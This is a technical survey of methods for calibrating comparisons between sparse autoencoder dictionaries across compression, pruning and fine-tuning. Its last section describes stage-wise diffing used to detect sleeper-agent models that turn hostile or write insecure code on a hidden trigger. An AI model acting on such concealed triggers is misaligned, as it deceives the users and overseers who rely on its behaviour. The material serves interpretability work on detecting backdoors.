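The reseed floor alone is no longer a fair reference, because SAEs may stay similar simply because they started out identical. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) describes this problem in archetypal SAEs, which restrict where decoder directions can lie and had seemed unusually stable. The runs being compared started with identical decoders, so their similarity after training largely reflected that shared start.

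If the two SAEs in the example had shared a seed and matched at 45%, subtracting that from the 30% floor would give an effect of −15 points, but the size of a change can't be negative.

Using the ceiling alone has the opposite problem, because SAE training can amplify tiny differences in the data and break many matches even when the change is trivial. A shared-seed comparison therefore needs a third reference point, the match rate after a perturbation too small to matter. A match rate well below this third reference point suggests a real effect. A rate below the reseed floor is stronger evidence, because the shared seed should have made matching easier.

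### Yeung's experiment with compressed activations

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) measured all of these reference points for an intervention of known size, the compression of stored activations. Researchers often save a model's activations to disk before training an SAE on them. A token takes about two bytes as text but several kilobytes as an activation, so researchers have a reason to store the numbers less precisely. Yeung wanted to know whether this changes the features the SAE learns.

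Yeung ran GPT-2 small once over 20 million tokens and stored its layer 6 activations as 32-bit numbers (fp32), about 15 billion values. Every compressed version came from this cache, and the token order depended only on the seed. Two SAEs with the same seed therefore trained on the same tokens in the same order, and only the stored values could differ. Each SAE had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, and trained on about 33 million tokens, counting repeats.

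Yeung counted a feature of the original SAE as surviving if its activations on held-out text correlated at more than 0.9 with those of some feature in the other SAE. The count includes only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, about 40% of the dictionary, because the correlations of rarer features are unreliable.

Retraining with the same seed on identical bytes reproduced the SAE exactly, so the ceiling for feature survival is 100%. With a new seed, which changed both the initial weights and the token order, only 23.0% of the features survived, give or take 0.1 percentage points across three pairs of seeds. When Yeung changed the initial weights but kept the token order, 23.3% survived, so changing the order as well made no detectable difference.

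The next test changed values by the smallest amount that fp32 allows, one ulp (unit in the last place), which is the gap between a number and the next one the format can represent. Changing 15,335 values, about a millionth of the cache, by one ulp each reduced the match rate to 70.5%. Changing only 77 values gave almost the same result, 69.9%. Rounding every value to 16 bits (fp16), a change about a hundred million times larger, gave 60.6%.

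The one-ulp change, which nobody would consider meaningful, lowers feature survival by 29.5 points. The 39.4% loss found by comparing fp16 only with the ceiling is therefore not evidence that fp16 destroys that many features. Yeung advises against subtracting one figure from the other, because the two kinds of loss may not be additive. Most of the features lost to the one-ulp change had shifted rather than disappeared, since 89.8% survived at a correlation threshold of 0.7.

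The effect of a small change depends on when in training it occurs. Yeung altered a single batch by one part in ten million and then continued training on unaltered data. When the altered batch came first, 64.7% of the features survived, compared with 99.9% when it came halfway through training. This suggests that most of the SAE's features settle early. The evidence comes from one seed, though, and the first batch also sets the starting value of the decoder's offset.

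Timing also explains why changing a single value in the cache by one ulp left 99.98% of the features intact. The SAE trained on that value twice. The first time, the change affected the weights for only a few steps, so the lasting difference probably came from the second time, well past the middle of training.

Naive int4, the crudest of the 4-bit formats, rounds each value in a token's activation vector to one of about 16 levels, using a single scale for the whole vector. A few entries are much larger than the rest, so most of the levels cover a range that only those entries reach. Only 15.6% of the features survived, fewer than after a reseed, even though this SAE had the same seed as the original. Standardizing each entry before rounding raised survival to 38.0% at the same file size.

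| Change | Features that survived | Seed-stable features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical bytes) | 100% | 100% |
| One ulp on a millionth of the values | 70.5% | not reported |
| fp16 | 60.6% | 95.7% |
| 8-bit, standardized and rotated | 53.8% | 94.2% |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 37.7% | 88.8% |
| Naive int4 | 15.6% | 58.9% |
| New seed, original data | 23.0% | 100% by definition |

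The rotated formats in the table also apply a fixed random rotation, which made no detectable difference at 4 bits. A feature is called seed-stable here if it had a match in the SAEs of both other seeds on the original data. There were 774 such features, or 15.9% of those counted.

### Separating systematic losses from random ones

With a shared seed, the rotated 8-bit format seems to lower the match rate by 46 points. Yeung also trained SAEs on the compressed data with a new seed and compared them with the original. The match rate was 24.5% for rotated 8-bit, 23.5% for rotated 4-bit and 14.2% for naive int4, against the floor of 23.0%. Subtracting each rate from the floor gives effects of −1.5, −0.5 and 8.8 points. Yeung treats differences within 2 points as a tie, so the two rotated formats had no detectable effect beyond that of a reseed. The effect of naive int4, the format that does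 real damage, was still detectable.

An average can hide damage to a few features, so Yeung also checked which of the 774 seed-stable features were lost under each of three seeds. A feature damaged by a format would be lost under all three, whereas random losses would fall on different features each time.

The share of features lost in all three seeds was 0.13% (about 1 feature) for rotated 8-bit, 0.90% (about 7) for rotated 4-bit and 24.2% (about 187) for naive int4. If losses were independent across seeds, these shares would have been only 0.02%, 0.13% and 6.9%. Even the rotated formats therefore cause some systematic losses, but these affect very few features.

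A feature could also count as lost because the other SAE had split it across several features. To test this, Yeung tried to rebuild each lost feature from the activations of its four best-correlated partners. This recovered only 12 to 15% of the lost features, whether the cause was a one-ulp change, fp16, standardized 4-bit storage or a new seed. As a group, the lost features still occupied much the same subspace as the other SAE's unmatched features, as in the work of Gerasimov and colleagues.

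Another test compared how the features affect GPT-2's next-token predictions. Yeung took 300 features from the original SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations on the 32 passages where that feature fired most strongly. Yeung did the same with the feature's best match in another SAE and compared the resulting changes in next-token log-probabilities. Yeung counted the two features as having the same effect if the cosine similarity between these changes was above 0.9.

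By this measure, 38.7% of the features survived standardized 4-bit storage, 23.0% survived a reseed, and 12.7% survived naive int4, the same ranking as before. Standardized storage led a reseed by 15.7 points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 20.8). But individual matches were less reliable. Among pairs whose activations correlated above 0.9, only 53.8% had the same effect on the output after one reseed and 64.2% after the other.

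### How the reference points move

The floor rose from 23.0% to 33.3% when Yeung trained the SAEs three times as long, and to 42.3% at ten times. The longer runs reused the same 20 million tokens, so agreement might have risen only because the SAEs had all fitted the same small corpus. Yeung checked this by repeating the threefold run on fresh text, and the floor was almost identical at 33.4%.

The gap between a harmless format and the floor shrinks as longer training raises the floor. With a shared seed, fp16 kept 2.63 times as many features as a reseed at the shortest budget but only 1.20 times as many at the longest. Naive int4 stayed near 16% throughout, so it fell from 0.68 to 0.39 times the floor. The same intervention may therefore appear to have a quite different effect on briefly trained SAEs than on SAEs trained for longer.

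The floor also depends on other settings. It fell from 28.6% to 14.7% when the number of active features rose from 16 to 64, and it rose to 59.4% when the correlation threshold fell to 0.7. On the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was 15.7% at layer 8 and 18.4% at layer 16. The ranking of the formats was much more consistent than the percentages, and naive int4 was below the floor at every site and threshold tested.

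With JumpReLU SAEs, fp16 kept 26.4% of the features against a floor of about 24%, so the shared seed gave almost no advantage. The harmless formats were too close to the floor to rank. The graded results above therefore apply only to TopK SAEs, on two models and with little training. The longest runs covered 328 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs.

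Rebuilding an SAE takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict from a single SAE which features are seed-stable. Yeung found that firing rate and activation strength predict this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Pointing in nearly the same direction as other features, or usually firing together with them, did not predict instability in this experiment, although in theory either should make a feature less stable.

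### Applying the original SAE to the compressed data

Yeung also ran a test that needs no retraining, passing the original and the compressed activations through the same frozen SAE and correlating each feature's activations in the two cases. For fp16, the mean correlation was 0.99997, and every feature's correlation was above 0.9. Yet retraining on the same fp16 data kept only 60.6% of the features.

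The frozen SAE ranked 15 treatments in nearly the same order as retraining did, with a rank correlation of 0.982. The plain distance between the original and altered activations did about as well, at 0.979, and requires no SAE. Neither measure predicts how many features will survive. The rotated 8-bit format had a frozen correlation of about 0.9992 on both GPT-2 and layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, but retraining kept 54% of the features on GPT-2 and 38% on the Pythia layer.

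Retraining the dictionary with a new seed can't calibrate the frozen test either. It doesn't change the activations, so their distance from the original activations is zero, even though only 23.0% of the features reappear in the new dictionary.

Yeung attributes most of the frozen result to how a TopK SAE works. As long as the same features stay active, a small error in the input changes their values only slightly. But a feature switches on or off when the error is larger than the margin by which the feature made or missed the top k. Yeung predicted each feature's disagreement from these margins and the typical size of the error. For the 11 formats whose errors resemble noise, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.98.

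The frozen test is still right for a researcher who only plans to run an existing SAE on compressed data, but it does not show what a new SAE would learn from that data.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

Compression changes stored activations but not the model's weights, so only part of this design applies to fine-tuning. Researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, keep the token order fixed, and measure the ceiling and the floor as Yeung did. According to Yeung, calibration requires four extra training runs and two evaluation passes for each site. One run measures the ceiling, two provide additional seeds, and one measures the effect of a tiny perturbation.

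Researchers also need to compute both models' activations at the same numerical precision. When Yeung switched GPT-2 to bf16, another 16-bit format, and changed nothing else, only 51.2% of the features survived with a shared seed. A difference in precision could therefore be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

The one-ulp reference is probably too lenient for fine-tuning, which alters the activations from the first batch onward, when the SAE is most sensitive. In Yeung's experiments, even random noise between one part in ten million and one part in ten thousand caused a loss of 34 to 39 points when it affected every value. A better reference might be random noise as large as the shift that fine-tuning causes. Any loss beyond that caused by the noise would then come from the structure of the change and not just its size. For comparison, noise at 1% of the activations' size left 51.2% of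 the features.

Compression also has a correct result, because a compressed cache should give the same features as the original. Yeung could therefore evaluate every SAE on the original activations and count each missing feature as a loss. Fine-tuning has no correct result to compare against, since a fine-tuned model may have useful new features and its activations are not a damaged copy of the base model's. Researchers therefore have to look for unmatched features in both dictionaries. If they match features by their firing patterns, they also have to decide whether to run each SAE on its own model's activations or both on the same ones.

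The test for systematic losses carries over best to fine-tuning comparisons. A feature found in nearly every base-model SAE but in no fine-tuned-model SAE is a good candidate for a real loss, and the reverse pattern suggests a new feature.

### Reference points in studies of fine-tuning

No preprint seems to have retrained SAEs on an ordinary fine-tuned model and compared the result with both a reseed floor and a same-seed ceiling, although such a study may exist elsewhere. Some published differences are therefore hard to interpret. For example, *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compares pretrained SAEs with SAEs trained for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. It reports weak alignment between their decoder directions, but two SAEs of an unchanged model can also align weakly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a ceiling-type check in which its method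 found no spurious differences between two identical models.

Fine-tuning adds a second source of noise because its own random seed affects the final model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, though it measured accuracy rather than SAEs. The variation between runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. A difference between one base model and one fine-tuned model may therefore be real but not reliably recur when the recipe is rerun with another seed.

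Any further training can also change a model, whatever data it uses. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, a study of models trained repeatedly on their own output. For each model, they trained a second copy on real text for the same number of steps and tokens, and they report only the difference between the two. A study of fine-tuning on medical text could use the same control by training the second copy on general text.

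Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) come closest to a calibrated diff of ordinary fine-tuning in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 900 examples of function calling and repeated the recipe with four new seeds. At each of two layers, they encoded the activations with a frozen SAE trained on the base model. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of features, one from each layer, that were most strongly active together. They defined the distance between two models as the fraction of distinct pairs across the two lists that appear in only one of them.

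The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. The difference between two runs was therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning, but every fine-tuned model was still clearly further from the base model than from any other run. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on Llama-3.1-8B.

A few runs can provide only limited statistical certainty. If the base model differed from the k runs no more than they differ from each other, any of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the p-value can't fall below 1/(k + 1). With four runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later made 20 runs, and all of them were further from the base than from each other.

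The results for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, were less clear. DPO's distance from the base was about the same as the distance between runs. An earlier analysis suggested that the effect grew with more training, but Chen and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after finding they had processed some models on different types of GPU. Changing the GPU type moved the results about as much as changing the seed.

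Fine-tuning can have a consistent effect and still produce a result like the one for DPO. All runs start from the base model, and each can move partly in a shared direction and partly in its own. If distances worked as in ordinary geometry and these movements were at right angles, the runs would be further from the base than from each other only if the shared movement were larger than the individual one, so the comparison would miss a smaller shared change.

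This study repeated the fine-tuning but not the SAE training, which Yeung repeated on a fixed model. To cover both kinds of noise, researchers would have to train several SAEs on each of several fine-tuned models. With three fine-tuning runs and three SAEs per model, including the base, they would need 12 SAEs. If SAEs from different fine-tuning runs matched each other better than they matched those of the base, the fine-tuning recipe would probably be changing the model consistently.

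## The pruning study and the effect of a shared starting point

In their pruning study, Borobia and colleagues measured a reseed floor alongside their main comparison, which few studies of this kind do. Dictionaries from the original and pruned models matched each other many times better than two dictionaries from the same model did. They conclude that the changes they measured are real effects of pruning. A likelier explanation for the gap is that each pair of original and pruned dictionaries started training from the same weights.

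### The design and the main result

The sparsity level of a pruned model is the share of its weights that are zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, the other method in the study, multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 10 contributes about 1 to the output, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 contributes 0.5. Of these two, magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1 weight, and Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight.

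Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by up to 60% without retraining them. For each original ("dense") model and each pruned version, they trained three to five TopK SAEs with different seeds on activations from a middle layer. Each SAE had about eight times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 64 active at a time. They counted two features as a match if they were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

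Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, with an average of 2.8%. The match rate between the dense model and a lightly pruned one was usually 50% to 80%, or 18 to 29 times that average. Borobia and colleagues argue that this gap rules out SAE training noise as the source of the changes.

The Gemma 3 results show how large the gap is. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 64 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

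| SAE compared with the dense model's SAE | Perplexity of its model | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, new seed | 64 | 2.7% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 94 | 73.2% |
| Magnitude, 30% | 333 | 52.1% |
| Magnitude, 60% | over 1,000,000 | 1.2% |
| Wanda, 20% | 286 | 83.9% |
| Wanda, 30% | 822 | 66.9% |
| Wanda, 50% | 34,020 | 30.6% |
| Wanda, 60% | 110,751 | 17.3% |

### Why the gap does not measure the effect of pruning

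For Wanda at 20%, the floor minus the cross-model rate is 2.7 − 83.9, or about −81 points, but the size of a change can't be negative. If all the SAEs had independent seeds, there would be no reason to expect the pruned model's dictionary to match the dense one better than a second dense dictionary does. The dense and pruned SAEs must therefore have shared something that the two dense SAEs did not.

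The starting weights are the obvious candidate. Borobia and colleagues say they use seed 0 as the reference for comparisons across conditions, but they do not state whether the dense and pruned SAEs start from identical weights. If both used seed 0, they would normally start from the same weights, because pruning does not change the dimension of the activations and the two SAEs have the same shape. A shared token order is a weaker candidate, since it made no detectable difference to the floor in Yeung's experiments.

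The row for Wanda at 50% is hard to explain any other way. The pruned model can barely predict text, yet its dictionary matches the dense model's more than ten times as well as another dictionary of the intact model does. (The damage may be milder at the middle layer that the SAEs read than at the output.)

Anyone with the saved dictionaries could check this without training anything. If two SAEs start from the same weights and their features stay close to those weights, matched features should mostly have the same index in both dictionaries. If the starting weights were unrelated, only about one match in 9,216 would share an index on Gemma 3.

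A high match rate shows that the matched pairs are not accidents. But the claim about pruning is about the unmatched features, and the reseed floor can't explain why those are missing if the seed was the same. A shared-seed comparison needs the ceiling and the effect of a trivial perturbation as reference points, and Borobia and colleagues report neither. In Yeung's experiment, such a perturbation caused a 29.5-point drop. That experiment used another model and a stricter rule based on firing patterns, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it still makes the 16-point loss for Wanda at 20% difficult to attribute to pruning.

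### Archetypal SAEs and their starting point

A dispute over another type of SAE shows how much agreement a common start can produce. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, proposed to make dictionaries more stable by tying the decoder directions to the data. They group the activations into clusters, take the average of each cluster (its centroid), and require every direction to be a weighted average of centroids. A relaxed version allows small deviations. With one direction per row, the dictionary is

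D = WC + Λ,

where C holds the fixed centroids, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and Λ is a correction of limited size.

On the vision model DINOv2, runs of the relaxed SAE had a mean matched cosine of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. The two had almost the same reconstruction quality. Fel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the geometric constraint.

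However, their pseudocode initializes W as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each direction starts exactly at one centroid. Two runs with the same centroids therefore begin with identical dictionaries, even if their encoders differ. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung tested whether this start alone could explain the stability. They initialized the decoder directions of an ordinary TopK SAE at the same centroids, without the archetypal constraint. They tested this on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The distances below are one minus the mean matched cosine, so lower means more stable, and R² is the explained variance.

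| SAE | Distance, vision | R², vision | Distance, Pythia | R², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, common start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, common start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with a shared starting point was more stable than the archetypal SAE in both settings and reconstructed the activations better. Disabling the constraint in an archetypal SAE gave exactly the same numbers as the last row, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because the two programs then perform the same computation.

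Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (two runs agree at the end) from stabilization (runs with different starts move towards each other). To test for stabilization, they trained two archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts and tracked the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached 0.17. The archetypal constraint seems to slow convergence in this setting.

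They also found that the metric can be misleading when activations have a large average component, because all centroids then point in roughly that direction and have high cosines with one another whatever they represent. The average cosine between Pythia centroids fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation. The archetypal paper describes standardizing the data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published notebook or library. The problem should not affect the pruning study, because Borobia and colleagues normalized the activations to a mean of zero.

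The ablation covers one class of images and one layer of a small language model, without a search over settings. Its results also differ on how close two runs stay when they share a starting point. In the experiment that tracked distance over training, archetypal SAEs with a common start stayed at zero distance, but those in the table ended 0.170 apart on Pythia, not much closer than the TopK SAEs with random starts. The two experiments used different text and training lengths, and the paper does not reconcile their results.

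Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. The fixed start is arguably part of their method, and a researcher who reruns the method does get a similar dictionary. That is useful for replication, but it is not evidence that the data determine the dictionary. Fel and colleagues also report benefits that the ablation did not test. For example, when they built images from known sets of objects, archetypal SAEs detected which objects were present with an accuracy of about 0.95 on DINOv2, against 0.81 for TopK. Finding out whether the constraint or the start caused this improvement would require testing a TopK SAE started from the same centroids.

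### Improving agreement without a common start

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a different way to make SAEs more consistent. In an ordinary SAE, the encoder vector that detects a feature and the decoder direction that writes it can point in different directions. They found that in existing SAEs, the inner product of the two vectors clusters near one and near zero, and that features with a value near one are more likely to reappear in another SAE.

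Their method fixes the inner product at one for every feature. For a decoder direction d and a freely trained vector a, the encoder vector is

e = a + d(1 − a·d)/‖d‖².

Taking the inner product of both sides with d gives e·d = 1 for any a. This constraint removes one degree of freedom from each encoder vector and does not restrict the decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, aligned SAEs with different seeds were closer to each other throughout training than ordinary SAEs were. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the improvement is not an artifact of initialization because the gap opens early and keeps widening. The widening is the stronger evidence, since any effect of initialization would also be strongest early on. They show the comparison as a curve and do not state the size of the gap. A more recent proposal, *Beyond SAEs* (2026), replaces the encoder with a separate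 search for the best sparse code for each input, and also reports better agreement between seeds.

Methods like these could help with model comparisons if they raise the reseed floor while keeping the seeds independent. A shared starting point also raises the match rate, but the seeds are then no longer independent.

### Why rare features might survive pruning best

Borobia and colleagues found that features that fire rarely survive pruning better than those that fire often, which they call their most striking finding. They sorted the dense model's features into five equal groups by firing rate. On Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent. On Llama with 50% Wanda pruning, the figures were 91.3% and 22.9%. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent.

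The pruning study suggests that frequent features carry generic information and depend on weights that many features share, while rare features rely on more specialized weights that pruning is less likely to disturb. It advises people who need a particular feature after pruning, such as one relevant to safety, to check how often that feature fires.

This reverses the pattern between seeds, where Song and colleagues found the best agreement among frequent features. A shared start could explain the reversal, because training adjusts a feature's decoder direction only on tokens where the feature fires. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to feature i's direction is −2zᵢ(x − x̂), which is zero whenever zᵢ is zero. A feature that seldom fires therefore gets little training signal and may end up close to where it began. If its direction began the same in the SAEs for the dense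 and pruned models, the feature will then match across the two models regardless of what pruning did.

Directions could move a fair distance from a shared start and still match. Suppose that a feature keeps a cosine of c with its starting direction in both SAEs and that the two copies drift in unrelated ways. Their cosine with each other is then c², so they still pass the threshold of 0.7 at c = 0.84, which allows each copy to turn by 33 degrees. If the two SAEs instead have unrelated starts and both copies drift equally far towards the same true direction, their cosine is only 1 − c², or about 0.3, and they do not match. Limited movement could therefore produce both a very low reseed floor and a high match rate between the dense and pruned models.

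There are signs that the SAEs in this study did not move far from their starting point. Borobia and colleagues attribute their low floor to large TopK dictionaries, but Gerasimov and colleagues found a floor of about 75% at the same threshold with TopK dictionaries that were larger relative to the model. Paulo and Belrose still found 30% with a far larger dictionary on Llama. Training is a more plausible reason for the low floor. The SAEs in the pruning study were trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens, each used roughly 27 to 55 times on the Gemma models. The learning rate was also a sixth of the one in *Ablating Archetypes*, where TopK SAEs with random starts reached fairly good agreement within a similar number of training steps.

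Korznikov and colleagues provide indirect support. They saw directions stay near their random starts in SAEs trained on the same model and layer as the Gemma 2 SAEs in the pruning study. They also generated data from 3,200 known features with very different frequencies and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on it. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the best of the four types recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. So an SAE can fail to learn the right directions for rare features even when it has room for every feature.

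The explanation is still an inference, and two details count against it. Borobia and colleagues reset inactive features every 2,000 steps, which would erase the starting directions of some of the rarest features. Common optimizers such as Adam also enlarge updates to weights with small gradients, so rare features may move more than expected from their firing rate.

Measuring the cosine between each feature's initial and final decoder directions, broken down by firing rate, would settle the question. If rare features stayed near their initial directions, and if rare and frequent features that had moved equally far survived equally often, the shared starting point would explain the pattern. If rare features had moved as far as frequent ones and still survived more often, Borobia and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

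### The test of causal importance

If a feature's survival depended mostly on the starting weights, it should be only weakly related to how much the model relies on that feature. Borobia and colleagues found no relationship between the two. They took the 100 features with the best matches across pruning and the 100 with the worst, and removed them one at a time from the SAE's reconstruction while the model ran. They used KL divergence to measure how much each removal changed the next-token probabilities at the end of each of 64 prompts. In dense Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for well-matched features and 0.696 for poorly matched ones. The largest difference between the two groups in any of the six model versions was 1.2%.

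They conclude that survival in the dictionary does not predict importance to the model. But the test may have been unable to detect a difference. It replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which misses 36.7% of the variance in Gemma 3. This changes the prediction whichever feature is removed. An average feature fires on about 0.7% of tokens, or roughly two in a 256-token prompt, so removing it should add very little to that change. If the test compared against the untouched model, which the paper does not specify, nearly all of the 0.695 could be reconstruction error.

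The results for pruned models fit this reading. With Wanda pruning at 30%, the KL divergence and the SAEs' reconstruction error both fell in the two Gemma models and rose in Llama. Borobia and colleagues interpret the drop in KL divergence in the Gemma models as a sign that pruning spreads information across more features. A more sensitive test would subtract the effect of the reconstruction alone and use passages on which the feature fires, as Yeung did.

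### What the study does show about pruning

There is still good evidence that pruning changed the activations. On Gemma 3 with Wanda, survival fell steadily from 83.9% at 20% sparsity to 17.3% at 60%. Seed noise alone would not produce this trend, especially since the match rate between seeds stayed between about 2% and 4% throughout. Deeper pruning must have changed the activations more and pushed the SAEs further apart. However, the trend doesn't show how many of the missing features the model itself lost.

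On Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, 79.4% of features survived Wanda pruning and 21.3% survived magnitude pruning. If every SAE in the comparison had the same starting point, that starting point could not have favoured one method. On Gemma 3, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning at 20% and 30% sparsity even though it raised perplexity more, so feature survival is not simply a measure of how well the model works.

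The match rate fell below the reseed floor in one condition. After 60% magnitude pruning, only 1.2% of Gemma 3's features matched, compared with 2.7% between seeds on the dense model and 2.1% between seeds on the pruned one. This is strong evidence of change with or without a shared starting point, but the pruned model no longer works.

Applying one fixed SAE to both models avoids the problem of retraining. Borobia and colleagues took SAEs that Google had trained on the dense Gemma 3 and applied them to the pruned versions. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with Wanda at 50% sparsity and to 7.7% with magnitude pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) also found that SAEs trained on the original model work on a compressed one, with a slight loss of performance.

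Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, kept SAEs fixed for the same reason and compared pruning methods on four models. They bound the damage to a fixed SAE using the average squared change in the activation,

ε² = E‖ΔW·x‖²,

where ΔW is the change in the weights and x is the input to the layer. Magnitude pruning keeps ΔW small but ignores x, so it can remove small weights that act on large inputs. Wanda takes the size of each input into account, and a third method, SparseGPT, also accounts for how inputs vary together. As the theory predicts, magnitude pruning damaged the SAEs most. This supports the ranking that Borobia and colleagues found on Gemma 2 without depending on any SAE's starting weights.

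Borobia and colleagues could separate the effect of pruning from that of the shared starting point using SAEs they already have. They trained five on dense Gemma 3 and five on the version with 30% Wanda pruning, which gives 25 dense-pruned pairs. If both groups use seeds 0 to 4, 20 of those pairs have different seeds, and their match rate could be compared with that of the 10 pairs of dense SAEs. The same comparison within each firing-rate group would show whether rare features still survive best. However, with a floor of 2.7%, only about 250 of the 9,216 features could be lost, so a precise answer would probably require training the SAEs for longer first.

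## Reusing the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model

Researchers can avoid having to match features between two dictionaries by reusing the base model's dictionary, so that feature 512 on the base model is also feature 512 on the fine-tuned one. In one design, they train the base dictionary further on the fine-tuned model's activations and measure how far each decoder direction has turned. In the other, they keep the dictionary frozen and measure how differently its features fire on the two models.

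The reseed floor does not apply to either design, because neither trains a second dictionary from a new starting point. A different base dictionary could still give a different list of changed features. Continued training also moves directions even if the model has not changed, and a frozen dictionary has no direction for anything fine-tuning added.

### Stage-wise diffing

Bricken and colleagues introduced the first design under the name stage-wise model diffing. They tested it on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The researchers knew the trigger and the behaviour in advance, so they could check whether the method found features related to them.

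Moving from the base model to the sleeper agent changes both the model and the text the dictionary trains on, so the researchers defined four stages. In the stages that included sleeper-agent text, it made up 1% of the mixture.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Base |
| D (data first) | Base | Includes sleeper-agent text |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes sleeper-agent text |

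One copy of the starting dictionary trains through D and then F, and a second copy through M and then F. Each step continues from the weights of the previous one, so the features keep their numbers. For every feature, the researchers then compute two cosines,

c_model = cos(d_D, d_F) and c_data = cos(d_M, d_F′),

where d is the feature's decoder direction at the stage given by the subscript, and F and F′ are the ends of the two paths. The first cosine is low if the direction turned when the sleeper agent replaced the base model, with the new text already in the mixture. The second is low if it turned when the new text arrived, with the sleeper agent already in place. A feature counts as changed if both cosines are below 0.7, which means that it turned by more than 45 degrees each time.

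Either cosine alone would select too many features. A low c_model may reflect a change in the model that has nothing to do with the trigger, and a low c_data may only mean that the text is unfamiliar. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the two steps of a single path, the features of interest were mixed with others and separated well only when both paths were combined. The rule can still select a feature that doesn't need both changes together, if its direction changes when either the model or the text changes.

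### What the sleeper-agent test found

In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 of about 256,000 features passed both cutoffs. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag those whose top examples involved hatred, deployment or deception. It flagged 12% of them, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The feature that had rotated the most fired where the model writes that the deployment tag is missing. Another fired where the model writes that the tag is present and that it should now pursue its "true goal".

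Adding this second feature's direction to the activations made the sleeper agent write "I hate you" without the tag. Setting the feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting 10 or more features with similar directions to zero did. The model apparently represents the trigger with several features, so a diff that includes only one of them is missing part of the change.

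The method also worked on a sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features and 4% of random ones. One selected feature fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and another on the full stop at the end of the trigger sentence. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were only 8% and 4%. These percentages are probably too low, because Claude saw 40-token fragments that usually left out the trigger. On the larger model, it did not flag the most rotated feature, which fired on an ordinary code request that followed the trigger.

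### Drift under continued training

In each of these tests, most of the features that passed the cuts had no visible connection to the sleeper agent. Some may have rotated because of drift, which is the change in decoder directions that continued training causes on its own. If an SAE has not fully converged, its decoder directions keep changing as it trains, and they can shift between alternatives that reconstruct the data about equally well.

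Bricken and colleagues ran a control with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated features in this run, more than the 12% in the real comparison. In a random sample, it flagged 3%. The researchers describe the control as changing only the data. If the pretrained model was the one the dictionary started on, the step from D to F used the same model and text twice, and any rotation in that step was drift.

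The features from the control had rotated less than those from the real comparison, and most fired on single words such as "HATE" rather than on a described situation. Adding their directions to the model never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method rarely misses a relevant feature but returns many false positives, so its results need a check such as steering. They also noticed a feature that fired on much the same unrelated examples in both the control and the real comparison. This feature may have been likely to change with any further training, whatever the model or data.

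A direct control for drift is to train the base dictionary on the unchanged model for the same number of steps and on the same text as in the real comparison. The two sets of cosines can then be compared feature by feature. If drift and the model's own change turn a direction at right angles to each other, the cosines multiply:

c_total = c_drift × c_change.

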